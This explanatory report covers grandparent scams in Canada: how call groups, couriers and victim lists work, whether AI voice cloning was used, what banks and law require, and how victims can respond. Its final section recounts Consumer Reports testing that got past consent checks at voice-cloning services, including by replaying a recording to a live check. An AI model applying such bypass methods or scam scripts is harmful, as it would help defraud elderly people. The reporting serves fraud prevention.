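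Resemble AI's list of incidents includes McCaw's call, which CTV inferred had used AI. The number of entries is therefore an unreliable measure of how common voice cloning is, because more news coverage of AI can increase it even if criminals have not changed their methods.

### Looking for a confirmed clone

A recording good enough to analyse could confirm that a caller used a cloned voice. So could a computer or phone seized by police that held samples of the relative's voice and the generated speech, or matching records from a cloning service. Someone who took part could also admit using a cloned voice and explain how the group did it.

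A recording alone might not be enough to establish whether the call used AI. One classifier distinguished clones from real voices with 86% accuracy in the laboratory. If it were equally accurate for both kinds of voice, and a recording of McCaw's call tested as a clone, the probability that the call used AI would rise from 0.34 to about 0.76. The classifier would probably be less accurate on a traditional phone line. Finding a sample of Mike's voice on a suspect's computer, next to a clip about a car accident, would be much stronger evidence.

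The closest to a confirmed family case is in Greece, where police broke up a group in September 2026 that they say used AI tools to clone the voices of victims' relatives. Police estimate that the group took over €1 million, according to Enikos' *To ελληνικό FBI «ξεσκέπασε» AI απάτη-«μαμούθ»* (2026). They arrested two young men in Nea Ionia, near Athens, and the case file names four other people, according to Skai.gr's *ΕΛ.ΑΣ.: Εξαρθρώθηκε σπείρα που χρησιμοποιούσε AI για να κλωνοποιεί φωνές συγγενών* (2026). Niakari's *Η νέα πιο επικίνδυνη τηλεφωνική απάτη* (2026) reports that officers caught the two in the act with €30,000.

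The Greek case is better evidence than a victim's impression because investigators have suspects and may have their equipment, but it is still a police accusation. A trial could show whether the police recovered cloned audio or relied on what the victims said they heard. Relying on the victims' accounts would leave the same doubt as in McCaw's case.

Two other cases from the autumn of 2026 involve alleged imitations of people outside the victim's family. Police say scammers used AI to copy a sheriff's voice so they could impersonate him (Cole, 2026, *Police Say Scammers Used AI to Clone a Sheriff's Voice*). CaraComp's *AI Voice Cloning Fraud* (2026) describes charges against three men accused of using cloned voices of executives to steal US$129 million. The charges are unproven, and CaraComp sells face-recognition software.

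If the allegations are true, it makes sense that scammers would start with sheriffs and senior executives. They are likely to have spoken in public, so recordings of them are easy to find. A scammer can also use a sheriff's voice on many victims, and a single company can lose far more than a family. A clone of Mike's voice would work only on the few people who know him, so it is worth less to a criminal unless finding the recording and the phone number takes almost no effort.

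As of early December 2026, no recording, seized equipment or confession appears to have publicly confirmed the use of a voice clone in a Canadian emergency scam. This is only weak evidence that clones are rare, because police can seldom tell whether a caller used one. Most victims have no recording, few report the fraud, and anyone police catch collecting the cash may not know how the caller produced the voice.

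## Who collects the cash and who runs the calls

The callers can be in another province or country, but someone has to collect the cash in person. The groups that police have broken up split the work between callers and couriers, so the courier who came to McCaw's home was probably neither "Mike" nor the lawyer.

The clearest account of such a group comes from a US case against people who phoned American grandparents from call centres in the Dominican Republic. Investigators identified more than 400 victims, who were 84 years old on average and lost over US$5 million in total, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Operators of Transnational Elder Fraud Scheme Plead Guilty*. An "opener" called first and pretended to be a grandchild who had been in an accident. A "closer" then phoned as the grandchild's attorney and asked for money. Managers supervised and paid both. *Thirteen Individuals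 Charged for Operating Transnational Elder Fraud Scheme*, the department's August 2025 announcement of the charges, adds that the managers allegedly handed out scripts and that a scoreboard showed which openers and closers had brought in money.

In one opener's script, the grandchild had travelled to a funeral, crashed into a car that ran a red light, and been arrested for drunk driving, according to The Maine Wire (2025). The opener then gave the target the phone number of a supposed public defender.

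An opener has to sound like a relative for a few sentences, while a closer, posing as a lawyer, has to answer questions about courts and money. A group that used voice clones would need them only for the opener's part, because the victim has never heard the lawyer's voice before.

### Where the phone numbers come from

Openers work from lists. Canadian police searched call centres around Montreal in June 2024 and seized hundreds of "victim call lists". Donoghue's *Grandparent scam arraignment for first defendant* describes a page, filed in court by prosecutors, that listed 34 people in Vermont with their addresses, ages, phone numbers and estimated incomes. The person at the top was 78 and had an estimated income of US$300,000 to US$399,999.

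A caller can use a list like that to find people who might have savings, but not to learn their grandchildren's names or how they sound. An opener with only this information would have to guess a name or get the victim to supply one, as Neil did. If McCaw's caller already knew Mike's name, he had better information than the Vermont page contained.

Scammers can get some information about potential victims for free. An Ontario investigator said that one group chose people with landlines and used details publicly available on the internet, according to CTV News' *Grandparent scam suspects had ties to Italian organized crime, police allege*. Toronto Life's *The Phone Scammers Next Door* (2026) describes online sellers of lists of personal data, which they get from corrupt employees of banks and government agencies. Some lists marked people who had already lost money to a scam as worth trying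 again. The article is about callers who posed as bank staff, but an emergency-scam group could use the same lists.

### Why they want cash

Investigators can trace a bank transfer to an account, which a bank may be able to freeze. During one Ontario investigation, the Canadian Anti-Fraud Centre flagged many fraudulent bank accounts to police. Cash handed to a courier leaves no record of who received it, and no bank can reverse the payment.

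Scammers can also collect cash quickly. In January 2022, an 82-year-old man in West Vancouver withdrew $5,000 for a supposed grandson, then got a call saying someone would come for it. A man arrived at his door within minutes, according to West Vancouver Police (2022). The collector must have been waiting nearby, and his quick arrival left the victim almost no time to phone his family.

Some groups make the pickup seem secure. Toronto Police's *Money Returned in Grandparent Scam* describes a woman who withdrew $10,000 from two bank branches and then heard that a "court courier" was in her lobby. The caller told her to use a password with the courier before handing over the money, but such a password proves only that the courier and the caller are working together.

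The group still has to turn the cash into money it can use elsewhere. In the Dominican case, collectors known as "runners" paid it into accounts in the names of purported businesses or delivered it by hand to people in New York and elsewhere. One runner allegedly sent his boss a photograph of himself with stacks of cash and said he had just taken US$189,250 to a money transmitter. A different group, whose victims included people in Kentucky, laundered money through banks and cryptocurrency exchanges, according to the U.S. Secret Service (2025).

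### How the pickup exposes them

Couriers risk being identified in ways the callers don't, because victims see their faces. In Calgary, several victims gave police matching descriptions of a man, which led officers to a suspect they also connected to similar offences in British Columbia and Ontario, according to the City of Calgary. Officers arrested him in Richmond, British Columbia, and he faces 20 charges. A doorbell camera, lobby security footage or a neighbour who notices a licence plate could also identify a courier.

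Between 2021 and April 2024, police arrested more than 70 couriers for picking up money at victims' homes, with arrests in every province, according to the Canadian Anti-Fraud Centre. The centre described the groups behind the frauds as based in Quebec and operating across the country.

Arrests continued in the autumn of 2026. Police charged a Quebec man over a scam in Thunder Bay (Murray, 2026, *Quebec Man Charged in Thunder Bay Grandparent Scam Investigation*) and two Milton teenagers over one with a victim from Niagara Region (Lavoie, 2026, *Milton teens charged after victim from Niagara Region defrauded in ‘grandparent scam’*). In the Welland case, McGinnis reported the arrest of a man from Bowmanville, on the other side of Toronto. All four suspects came from outside the area where their alleged scam took place, which would fit with couriers who travel to collect cash, although the charges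 are unproven.

A second demand can bring the group another payment, but it adds risk because it requires another pickup at the same address. If the victim learns the truth before then, police know where the courier will be. The woman in Toronto became suspicious when the caller asked for another $11,000. She checked with her grandson, who phoned the police.

### Couriers who know and drivers who may not

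Police often call couriers "money mules", but the term covers people, some of whom know much more about the fraud than others. Hamilton Police's *Project Sharp* calls the mules in the Ontario investigation "unsuspecting couriers", while the Canadian Anti-Fraud Centre uses the same term for the 70 people under arrest.

Prosecutors said the ride-share drivers in the Dominican case did not know about the scam. A runner ordered a car to the victim's house, the caller told the victim to give the driver a package, and the driver took it to the runner nearby. Group members also ordered cars to take victims to the bank for more money. This arrangement keeps the victim from seeing the runner, but it creates a record. The ride-share company should know which account ordered the trip, how the customer paid, and where the driver went. The driver can also describe whoever took the package. A careful runner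 could use a stolen account and a false name, but would still have to meet the driver or pick up the package somewhere.

A courier who tells the victim he is a bail bondsman knows that something is wrong. In a Pittsburgh case, the courier who visited victims at home was a member of the conspiracy, according to the U.S. Department of Justice.

A person who takes a job collecting envelopes and asks no questions falls between these two cases. To convict someone of fraud in Canada, prosecutors must prove that the accused knew about the dishonest conduct and the risk to the victim's money, was reckless about them, or suspected the truth and deliberately avoided finding out. An unusually high fee, a password or an instruction to give a false name would help show that a courier was at least suspicious.

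Neil's money went to an Uber driver, who may not have known what was in the package. CTV calls the person who collected McCaw's cash "a courier", which does not show whether that person was part of the group.

### Project Sharp

The OPP began gathering intelligence on an emergency-scam group in September 2022. Detective Inspector Sean Chatland said it took a long time just to identify its members. In February 2023 the work became Project Sharp, a joint investigation by 11 Ontario and Quebec police services. On 18 April 2024 they announced 14 arrests in the Montreal area and 56 charges.

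Police identified 126 victims who together lost about $739,000 between 22 January and 8 April 2024. That averages about eleven victims a week and $5,900 each, close to McCaw's first payment of $6,000. The victims were between 46 and 95 years old, and the group mostly targeted people in Ontario. Fifteen victims paid more than once and lost over $243,000, or about $16,200 each. Police attributed more than $2.2 million in reported losses since February 2022 to the group, and Chatland suspected the real total was higher.

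A deputy chief of the Sûreté du Québec, the provincial police force, said the suspects belonged to a group with ties to traditional Italian organized crime. Four of the 14 were in custody at the time of the announcement and ten were on bail. Saugeen Times' *14 Arrested for using emergency Grandparent Scam across Canada* (2024) reports that the OPP charged a 24-year-old man from Waterloo, Ontario, in the same investigation in October 2024.

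The police release does not mention voice cloning. It describes callers who posed as an officer or lawyer and claimed to have the relative in custody, a scam that doesn't require anyone to imitate the relative. Chatland told reporters that the group also impersonated "loved ones", but CTV's account of the news conference doesn't mention software either.

### The Vermont indictment

The largest case goes back to at least April 2023, when US authorities arrested Otmane Khalladi in Miami, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Miami Man Charged in Connection with Grandparent Scam and Failure to Appear*. He has pleaded not guilty. In June 2024 Canadian police searched call centres in and around Montreal and found many of the other suspects on the phone to elderly people in Virginia. In February 2025 a grand jury in Vermont indicted 25 Canadians, and police arrested 23 of them on 4 March,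 according to the IRS's *25 Canadian nationals charged in Vermont* (2025). The IRS, the US tax agency, took part in the investigation.

Prosecutors allege that the group took more than US$21 million from elderly people in Vermont and over 40 other states between the summer of 2021 and the day of the searches. Some of the accused allegedly pretended to be the grandchild and others the attorney. A fake bail bondsman then collected the money, and the group moved it to Canada through cash deliveries and financial transactions, some involving cryptocurrency. Five alleged managers also face a money-laundering charge, which raises their maximum sentence from 20 years to 40.

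Since then the case has grown and moved slowly:

- In July 2025 the RCMP arrested Gareth West, the alleged leader, in St-Colomban, Quebec, according to Global News' *RCMP arrest alleged ringleader of massive $21M grandparent scam*. He was one of the two people who had avoided arrest in March.
- In March 2026 Jimmy Ylimaki, the other one, became the first of the 25 to appear in the Vermont court. He had fled to Costa Rica and then to Nicaragua, which has historically refused US extradition requests. At that point the rest were still facing extradition from Canada.
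- In May 2026 police in Canada arrested seven more people on a separate indictment, according to the IRS's *Seven additional Canadian nationals charged in connection with nationwide multimillion-dollar “grandparent scam”* (2026). With nine people whom prosecutors had charged earlier, that makes 41 accused.
- By late October 2026 Ylimaki had pleaded guilty, as Lapierre (2026), in *Montreal grandparent scammer who fled to Central America pleads guilty*, reports.

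Ylimaki was a closer. According to the IRS's *Canadian man detained in connection with “grandparent scam” indictment* (2026), officers found several call lists on his desk, and he had allegedly been making calls moments before they came in. The same document describes a script that the group had refined over time and false attorney names that callers sometimes used with more than one victim. Reusing a name lets investigators connect the victims.

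In their announcements, prosecutors describe people pretending to be grandchildren and lawyers, and never mention voice cloning. The omission is fairly good evidence that the group relied on human impostors, because officers searched its call centres during working hours and prosecutors would have had good reason to mention any cloning software found there.

### The Regina charges

Police in Regina arrested Ciprian Teodor, 50, and Alexandra Condurache, 40, both of Quebec, on 2 December 2025. The Saskatchewan RCMP said the two were jointly charged with three counts of fraud and two of attempted fraud. By then police had recovered about $20,000, nearly half of what the six victims known at the time had lost.

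Teodor pleaded guilty to defrauding 11 people of more than $5,000 each, according to Gray (2026), in *Man and woman from Quebec sentenced for roles in Saskatchewan grandparent scam*. Five of the victims were in Regina, five in Saskatoon and one in Balgonie. Condurache also pleaded guilty. In the Regina cases, someone other than the supposed grandson came to the house for the cash. Teodor and Condurache were probably collectors, since a caller would not have needed to travel from Quebec to Saskatchewan.

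The RCMP's announcement does not mention voice cloning or describe the supposed grandson's voice. This case is weaker evidence of a human impostor than the Vermont one, because police might learn very little about what the callers were doing from arresting two collectors.

### Offences and sentences

Canada can prosecute an emergency scam under its existing fraud law, because taking money by deceit is fraud whatever voice the caller uses. Each of McCaw's payments was over $5,000, the amount above which the maximum sentence rises sharply.

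| Offence under the Criminal Code | Maximum sentence | Charged in |
|---|---|---|
| Fraud over $5,000 | 14 years | Project Sharp, Regina |
| Fraud of $5,000 or less | 2 years | Regina |
| Possessing proceeds of crime over $5,000 | 10 years | Regina |
| Taking part in a criminal organization's activities | 5 years | Project Sharp |
| Committing an offence for a criminal organization | 14 years | Project Sharp |
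| Impersonating a police officer | 5 years | Project Sharp |
| Extortion | Life | Project Sharp |

Actual sentences can be much shorter. In July 2026 a Regina judge sentenced Teodor to 212 days in jail beyond time already served, followed by three years of probation, and ordered him to repay several victims.

US courts have given longer terms to people higher up. Paul Conneh of Moncton, New Brunswick, one of the nine people charged early in the Vermont case, recruited the fake bondsmen who collected and laundered the money. In October 2026 a judge sentenced him to 33 months in prison and ordered him to pay victims US$256,000, according to Noovo Info's *Un Canadien est condamné aux États-Unis pour avoir fraudé des personnes âgées* (2026). He took part for only three weeks in the summer of 2023, but the scam had about 20 victims in that time. Luis German Santos Burgos, who ran a call centre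 in the Dominican Republic, got 48 months.

The longest sentence went to Stefano Zanetti, a Canadian with ties to Montreal who led the group in the Pittsburgh case. In May 2026 he got 15 and a half years for a scheme that took millions of dollars from seniors. Prosecutors said he had lived beside a beach and spent victims' money on cocaine and a Porsche, according to Global News' *Grandparent scam funded cocaine, luxury toys, private flights* (2026). A collector risks less prison time than an organiser, but these sentences don't show that Canadian judges are lenient, because they come from two legal systems and very different cases.

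### What the cases suggest about McCaw's call

Nobody has reported a link between McCaw's case and any of these groups, but the scam closely followed their method, with a short opening by a relative, a lawyer who asked for the money, a courier and a second demand. She was probably dealing with an organised group of at least three people.

The cases also show that such a group does not need voice cloning. The Maine Wire reports that US authorities did not believe the Dominican callers had used AI to imitate relatives, though they warned that AI could make future scams more effective. Groups from the Montreal area were running the same fraud long before the software existed. The U.S. Secret Service (2019) describes one case in which an 86-year-old man wired US$4,300 to help a supposed grandson who said he had been in an accident in Bolivia. A grand jury charged five Canadians over that scheme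 in 2013.

Taken alone, these cases make it seem unlikely that McCaw's caller used a clone, but they all predate her call. The calls in Project Sharp and the Vermont case ended by June 2024, and cloning software has become much better since. The Regina calls, the most recent, came more than half a year before hers. A group that already has scripts, closers and couriers could add cloned voices without changing anything else.

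Cloning could also help a caller avoid identification. In the bank-impersonation case that Toronto Life describes, RCMP analysts matched a suspect's voice on a police body camera to calls that banks had recorded. A caller who used a clone would leave much less of his own voice on the recordings. The advantage is small in emergency scams for now, because families rarely record their calls.

If police are looking for McCaw's callers, the courier is probably their best lead. Someone came to her home for the cash, perhaps twice, and may have passed a camera or used a ride-share account. But most security systems delete old footage after a few weeks, and a courier who had only collected an envelope might know only a phone number for the callers.

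## What the bank could have done and who bears the loss

McCaw's bank probably owes her nothing under the rules in force in December 2026. She made both withdrawals herself, and in Canada a customer who is tricked into paying usually bears the loss. The bank still had two chances to interrupt the fraud before she left with the cash.

### At the counter

Few bank machines pay out $6,000 in a day, so McCaw almost certainly dealt with a teller. A teller can usually see a customer's balance, recent transactions and usual withdrawals, and might notice that the customer is upset or on the phone. But the screen doesn't show whether the customer needs the cash for a false bail demand or to pay a roofer.

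The second withdrawal was more unusual because it came soon after the first and McCaw borrowed the money. CP24 does not say whether anyone at the bank asked what either sum was for.

Neither withdrawal would have triggered an automatic report to FINTRAC, Canada's financial intelligence agency. Banks must report cash transactions of $10,000 or more, but only when they receive the cash.

A teller who suspects a scam has several options:

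| Response | How it could help | How it could fail |
|---|---|---|
| Ask what the cash is for | The word "bail" would alert a trained teller | The caller has supplied another answer |
| Describe the scam and ask if anyone has phoned | The customer may recognise the story | She believes her own emergency is real |
| Offer a bank draft or transfer instead | It leaves a record, and the bank may be able to stop it | The caller insists on cash |
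| Delay the withdrawal | She has time to learn the truth | She goes to another bank |
| Refuse it | The cash stays in the account | The money is hers, and the teller may be wrong |

Callers coach victims because a truthful answer to the first question could end the fraud. A good cover story explains both the size of the withdrawal and the need for cash, as Jane's did when she told her bank she was buying her grandson a car. Callers also benefit when the withdrawal is split, because the Toronto woman who took $10,000 from two branches would have looked less unusual at each one. A teller can get around some of this coaching by asking, for example, whether anyone has told the customer what to say at the bank.

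### Whether questions and delays prevent losses

Canada has almost no public data on how often tellers stop these withdrawals. Banks do not have to report fraud systematically to their consumer regulator, the Financial Consumer Agency of Canada (FCAC). According to the Canada Gazette's *Regulations Amending the Financial Consumer Protection Framework Regulations* (2026), the agency's regular data cover only cases where a customer complained and escalated the complaint.

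Under the United Kingdom's Banking Protocol, branch staff who suspect that a customer is withdrawing money for a fraudster can call the police, who give the call priority. UK Finance, the banks' trade association, has credited the scheme with stopping tens of millions of pounds of fraud a year. That figure counts the money customers had asked for, though some of them might have discovered the fraud in time anyway.

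Training also seems to help. In a six-month Virginia Tech study, staff who had taken AARP's BankSafe course saved customers about 16 times as much money as untrained staff did. But the course covers every kind of financial exploitation of older people, including theft by relatives, and a few large cases can strongly affect the total saved. The result therefore doesn't show that training would help as much against emergency scams.

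The main argument for delaying cash withdrawals is that victims learn the truth when they call their relatives. Neil phoned his son the day after he paid, and McCaw found out as soon as she called her brother. If either had had to wait a day for the cash, they might well have discovered the scam before paying. The callers' threat of a night in jail works against a delay because it makes a one-day wait seem cruel.

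Delays also affect honest customers. Suppose that one in 500 large cash withdrawals is for a scammer, and that a bank's checks flag 60% of those and 2% of the rest. Out of 10,000 withdrawals, the bank would flag 12 of the 20 scam victims and about 200 customers who weren't being scammed. These figures are invented, but scams are rare enough among withdrawals that most people a bank stops will probably be innocent. Asking them two questions is a minor inconvenience, but making all of them wait until the next day is a much larger one.

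### Authorised and unauthorised payments

A payment is unauthorised if someone else makes it without the customer's permission, such as a thief who gets into her account and sends a transfer. It is authorised if she makes it herself, even if she was deceived into doing so. McCaw's withdrawals were authorised in this sense.

The difference matters less in Canada than it might seem, because customers can also bear the loss from many unauthorised payments. The table follows the Canada Gazette, except for the table's last row, which applies the same rules to cash.

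| How the money was lost | Who bears the loss | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Unauthorised use of a credit card | The bank, apart from at most $50 | Federal law, unless the customer was grossly negligent |
| Debit card fraud beyond the customer's control | Usually the bank | A voluntary code that most banks have signed |
| A thief's wire or e-transfer from the account | The customer, if the bank so decides | No rule limits the customer's liability |
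| A transfer the customer made while deceived | The customer | She authorised it |
| Cash the customer withdrew and gave to a courier | The customer | She authorised the withdrawal, and the bank paid her |

Major card issuers waive even the $50. The debit card code also protects people tricked or forced into making a debit card payment. A victim who used her debit card at the counter could raise this in a complaint, but the bank could easily reply that the card payment went to the customer herself and the fraud happened afterwards at her front door.

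Cash is harder to get refunded than a transfer because no bank sends it to the criminal. In a transfer, the victim's bank sends money to an account the criminal controls, and both banks might have spotted something wrong.

### What the borrowed money costs

McCaw took the second sum from a line of credit, which lets a customer borrow up to a limit and charges interest on the unpaid balance.

CTV does not give her interest rate. At 8% a year, a rate chosen here for illustration, $6,250 costs $500 a year in interest if she repays none of it, or about $42 a month. To clear the debt in equal monthly payments, the payment M is

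M = (P × r) ÷ (1 − (1 + r)⁻ⁿ)

- P is the amount borrowed, $6,250.
- r is the monthly interest rate, which is 0.08 ÷ 12, or about 0.00667.
- n is the number of payments.

Over three years, or 36 payments, M comes to about $196. The payments add up to roughly $7,051, of which $801 is interest.

| Time to repay $6,250 | Monthly payment at 8% | Total interest at 8% | Total interest at 12% |
|---|---|---|---|
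| 1 year | $544 | $274 | $414 |
| 3 years | $196 | $801 | $1,223 |
| 5 years | $127 | $1,354 | $2,092 |

Someone who could afford only $100 a month at 8% would take nearly seven years to repay the debt and pay about $1,860 in interest. A line of credit also lets callers take money that the victim does not have. Without one, she can meet a second demand only if she has savings left or can borrow elsewhere.

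### Federal law in December 2026

Parliament has passed new duties for banks on fraud, but they are not yet in force.

| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| 26 March 2026 | Amendments to the Bank Act receive royal assent |
| 27 June 2026 | The Department of Finance publishes draft regulations |
| 5 November 2026 | The federal budget promises further anti-fraud legislation |
| 1 July 2027 | Scheduled start of the regulations |

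The amendments are in the Government of Canada's *Budget 2025 Implementation Act, No. 1* (2026), which leaves their start date to a later government order. The government intends them to take effect on the same day as the regulations. DLA Piper's *Canada proposes new anti-fraud regulations for banks* (2026) gives the July 2027 date for the draft regulations. As of early December 2026, the government does not appear to have published the final regulations.

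The amendments define "consumer-targeted fraud" to include a transaction that a customer authorised "as a result of coercion or deception". That seems broad enough to cover both of McCaw's withdrawals. Each bank will have to train the employees who deal with customers, and write and follow policies that set out:

- how it decides that a transaction is suspicious
- when it will suspend or cancel one
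- how it decides whether a customer is a victim of fraud
- whether the victim can get a remedy, and of what kind.

The bank sets all of these criteria itself. It could decide whether a second large cash withdrawal within a week needs a manager's approval, and it could decide never to refund cash. But it must follow any policy it adopts, so a customer could complain that a teller had skipped a required question.

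In a 2024 consultation, the Department of Finance asked whether to require banks to prevent or delay suspicious transactions and to accept liability for more kinds of unauthorised fraud. Consumer groups strongly supported the proposals. Industry groups opposed them and asked for a voluntary approach. The resulting law requires banks to write policies on suspicious transactions, but it neither requires a delay in any particular case nor extends their liability.

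Most of the draft regulations would have done little for McCaw. Banks would need a customer's express consent before switching on electronic transfers, but she paid in cash. Customers could lower their withdrawal limits, but a bank would have to raise them again without delay once it had verified the customer's identity. In an emergency scam, the person asking for the increase is the customer and would pass that check. The limits would also apply only to deposit accounts, so they would not have covered money from her line of credit.

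The government's own estimate of the benefits leaves out losses like hers. It puts them at $2.9 billion over ten years, against costs of $611 million, and counts only unauthorised payments. For 2027 it multiplies expected losses by the share of people likely to switch a feature off and by 38%, the share of fraud that is unauthorised:

- E-transfers: $651 million × 10% × 38% ≈ $25 million
- Wire transfers: $2.7 billion × 25% × 38% ≈ $257 million

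That makes about $281 million for a full year. The estimate includes only half of that for 2027 because the rules would start in July. The Canada Gazette says the extra steps might stop a few deceived customers, but treats the effect as too small and uncertain to count.

The reporting rules could be more useful for understanding cases like McCaw's. For each fraudulent payment, banks would have to record whether the customer authorised it, the payment method, whether the bank delayed or stopped it, and how much the bank refunded. This information is needed to judge whether questioning customers at the counter prevents fraud. However, the FCAC would report it to the finance minister each year in confidence, so the public might not see it.

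A second set of reforms is at an earlier stage. In March 2026 Ottawa began consulting on a National Anti-Fraud Strategy, and its proposals could make banks warn customers about fraud during large transfers (Singh, 2026, *Ottawa launches consultations on first national anti-fraud strategy*). The Government of Canada's *National Anti-Fraud Strategy Discussion Paper* suggests that Canadians should not bear the loss when a regulated organisation has failed in its duties. Such a rule could matter more to victims than anything Parliament has passed so far.

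November's budget advanced the plan but did not make it law. The government will consult on legislation covering banks, telecom companies and digital platforms, and expects to give details in 2027, according to *Canada Budget 2026* (Quintet, 2026). *Think Consumers* (Consumers Council of Canada, 2026) said in its headline that the budget's fraud promises "hinge on laws Ottawa has yet to write".

### Courts and the ombudsman

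A lawsuit against the bank would be difficult. In the best-known ruling on the question, *Philipp v Barclays Bank* (2023), fraudsters had persuaded a couple to send £700,000 to accounts in the United Arab Emirates. The UK Supreme Court ruled that a bank's basic duty is to carry out a customer's clear instructions, and that it does not have to question them just because someone may have deceived her. Canadian judges do not have to follow that decision, though a bank would certainly cite it. A victim would probably have a better case if staff had recognised the fraud and paid out anyway. Legal fees could also use up much of whatever she recovered from a $12,250 loss.

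Customers can complain for free, first to the bank, which has 56 days to deal with the complaint. If the bank's answer is unsatisfactory or late, the customer can go to the Ombudsman for Banking Services and Investments (OBSI). OBSI's *Response to the National Anti-Fraud Strategy Consultation* (2026) describes it as an independent, not-for-profit organisation that handles disputes with more than 1,500 financial firms. Since November 2024 it has been the only outside complaints body for banks. In June 2026 the FCAC updated its guideline on how banks must handle complaints, according to *Canada just updated rules for banks* (Docto, 2026).

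OBSI has traditionally been able to recommend compensation but not order a bank to pay it. It still received the highest grade, a B+, in the Consumers Council's first report cards on federal consumer agencies.

A complaint about cash should concentrate on what the staff saw and did, including whether the second withdrawal triggered an alert, what the teller asked, what notes the bank kept, and whether staff followed the bank's own rules. The bank's defence is strong if staff warned the customer clearly and were given a convincing cover story, and weaker if they handed over borrowed cash without asking any questions, though even then the bank may owe nothing.

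### The British refund scheme and cash

In the United Kingdom, banks have had to refund most victims of authorised transfer fraud since October 2024. The rules cover transfers between UK accounts through the Faster Payments and CHAPS systems. A victim can get back up to £85,000, though the bank may deduct an excess of up to £100. The sending and receiving banks split the cost equally. They can refuse a customer who was grossly negligent, unless a vulnerability affected her ability to protect herself.

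If McCaw had lived in England and sent £6,000 by bank transfer for the false bail demand, she would probably have got nearly all of it back. The scheme does not cover cash, so it would have paid nothing if she had given the money to a courier. She could still have complained to the UK's Financial Ombudsman Service that the branch should have stepped in.

A Canadian copy of the scheme would therefore not cover the losses in this case, and could encourage callers to ask for cash more often. In its *Briefing to the Standing Committee on Banking, Commerce and the Economy* (2025), the Public Interest Advocacy Centre (PIAC), a Canadian consumer group, proposes a broader rule under which no victim of fraud would bear the loss, whatever the method of payment.

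### Whether banks should have to pay

The main argument for refunds is that they give banks a financial reason to stop fraud. A bank that bears none of the loss gains little when a teller spends ten minutes questioning a customer. A Canadian senator who wanted the federal government to copy the British law said in a Senate debate that claims in Britain had dropped by 15% in a few months. That fits the argument, but a drop over such a short period could have other causes. Refunds also divide among millions of customers a loss that can ruin one household.

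Banks reply that they are only one of the businesses that scammers use. A phone company carried the call, and in some cases the relative's name came from a social media site. The Canadian Bankers Association wants the government to define each sector's responsibilities. Australia has done this through its Scams Prevention Framework. Since 1 July 2026, the framework has made banks, telecom companies and digital platforms legally accountable for preventing scams, according to Gupta's *Banks, telcos and digital platforms are now legally accountable for scam prevention* (2026).

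In July 2026, the Republican majority on a US House committee declined to make banks cover scams in which the customer authorised the payment, and instead backed slower availability of funds, according to *GOP fraud plan* (Pape, 2026). The UK already has mandatory refunds, but its fraud strategy for 2026 to 2029 puts more weight on prevention, according to Retail Banker International.

The case against automatic refunds is stronger when the loss is in cash. A bank can trace a transfer to the account that received it, but it can't easily tell a customer who gave $6,000 to a courier from one who kept the money and invented the courier. If banks had to refund both customers, they would probably make large cash withdrawals much harder for everyone.

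The idea in the government's discussion paper avoids some of this problem by tying the refund to a failure by the bank, since the bank can document whether the teller asked the required questions. A victim would get nothing if the staff had done their job and the callers' coaching had still worked. That is harsh, but the rule would give banks a reason to check. Its effect would also depend on how strict the banks' duties were, because banks that can write their own weak policies will seldom breach them.

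### The first hours and days

Acting fast matters even when the cash has gone, because the callers may be about to ask for more. "You go have a big cry," the head of a credit counselling agency advised victims, only half joking, in Reynolds (2026), in *You’ve been scammed. Now what?*. The practical steps are roughly these:

1. Stop paying, and stop talking to the callers. If a courier is on the way, call 911. Police may be able to catch the person at the door, and nobody should try to detain a courier alone.
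2. Phone the bank on the number printed on the bank card. Ask it to stop any payment that has not gone through, block further borrowing on the line of credit, and record the withdrawals as fraud.
3. Report the fraud to the local police and get a file number, then report it to the Canadian Anti-Fraud Centre .
4. Save the evidence. This includes the call log, voicemails, withdrawal receipts, any ride-share details and a written account of what each caller said. Ask neighbours and the building manager for camera footage within days, before their systems delete it.
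5. If the callers got a social insurance number or copies of identity documents, ask Equifax and TransUnion, Canada's two main credit bureaus, to put a fraud alert on the file.
6. Keep making at least the minimum payments on borrowed money while the bank considers a complaint, and ask it to lower or suspend the interest. It doesn't have to agree, but missed payments can damage the victim's credit record.

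*安省女子接到”亲弟弟”电话被骗$1.2万* (2026), a retelling of McCaw's story on the Chinese-language news site 华侨网, says her brother also told her to call the police at once. It does not say whether she did.

Victims sometimes get money back through criminal cases. Police in Saskatchewan recovered about $20,000, for example, and the Regina judge ordered Teodor to repay several people. Ottawa also plans a Financial Crimes Agency with its own asset recovery experts, according to Gowling WLG. The agency seems more likely to pursue large networks than one family's $12,250, though the family might benefit if the callers belonged to such a network.

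### Recovery fraud

People who have lost money to one scam are targets for another, and the lists that Toronto Life described marked previous victims as worth trying again. In a recovery fraud, someone offers to get the victim's money back in return for a fee, a tax payment or access to her bank account. The caller may claim to be a lawyer, a police officer or an investigator, and may know the exact amount and date of the loss. Those details are weak evidence that the caller is genuine, because the original callers can sell them and a victim who has spoken to the news has made some of them public.

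In a common variation with no mention of a fee, someone posing as a bank investigator tells the victim a dishonest teller helped the scammers, and asks her to withdraw more cash so the bank can examine the notes. The story turns her anger at the first fraud into a reason to take part in the second, and gives her a reason to lie to the teller.

Police, the Canadian Anti-Fraud Centre and OBSI do not charge victims to take a report or consider a complaint, and they do not need victims to withdraw cash. A lawyer may legitimately ask for money in advance, but the victim can look the lawyer up in the Law Society of Ontario's directory and phone the office at the number listed there.

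## What can stop a call with a false voice

McCaw could have exposed the fraud by phoning her brother before she paid anything, whether the voice she heard was a clone or a human impostor. A code word would also have worked against either, if she and Mike had agreed on one and she had remembered to ask for it. Technical barriers are less reliable. Several work only against clones, and none would have been certain to stop this call.

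### Checks by cloning services

A company that sells voice cloning can check whether the speaker agreed to the cloning, find out who the customer is, and refuse to generate suspicious messages. Consumer Reports, an American non-profit that tests products, published a study of six services in March 2025. Its researchers tried to clone a colleague's voice from public online recordings and easily succeeded with four of the six, according to Brookman's testimony to a US Senate subcommittee, *Statement of Justin Brookman* (2025).

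| Service | Consent check | Needed to open an account |
|---|---|---|
| Speechify, PlayHT, Lovo | A box to tick | A name, an email address or both |
| ElevenLabs | A box to tick | More than a name and email address |
| Resemble AI | A set phrase, recorded live | More than a name and email address |
| Descript | A recorded consent statement | A name, an email address or both |

Even the live recording was easy to fake at Resemble AI, where the researchers got past the check by playing a recording from a computer, according to NBC Miami. Descript's check was harder to beat, but a clone made with another service could read out the consent statement, so lax checks at one company can weaken another's.

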